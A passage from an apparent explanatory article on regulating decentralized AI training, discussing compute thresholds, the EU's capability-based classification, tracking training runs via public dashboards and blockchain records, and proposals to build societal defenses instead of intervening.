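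Raising the thresholds to follow the frontier would keep the number of cases manageable but exempt models as capable as those that worry legislators today. If legislators mainly want early warning about new dangers, the threshold should rise with the frontier. If they want to control a specific capability, such as help with biological weapons, it should fall as training that capability takes less compute.

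The EU's power to classify a model by its capabilities avoids part of this problem, because it doesn't depend on compute. But someone has to test the model first, which is easy if its weights are published. A network that keeps its weights private could refuse access, and the Commission would then need someone from whom to demand it.

Regulators could start by following the public dashboards and blockchain records, estimating each large run's compute, and asking its operator for a named contact and an emergency shutdown plan. A few analysts could do this for the handful of runs that now exist. This approach would depend on the operators' cooperation, and it would stop working if a project achieved its goal of having no operator.

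Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene at all if decentralized models stay far behind the frontier and people can develop good enough defenses in the meantime. They recommend judging decentralized training by the risk it adds beyond what other models already pose, and they support more research on how society can withstand widely available AI. For cyberattacks, that could mean using the newest models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But defenders have to pay for this work in advance, against threats that may never come from a decentralized network.
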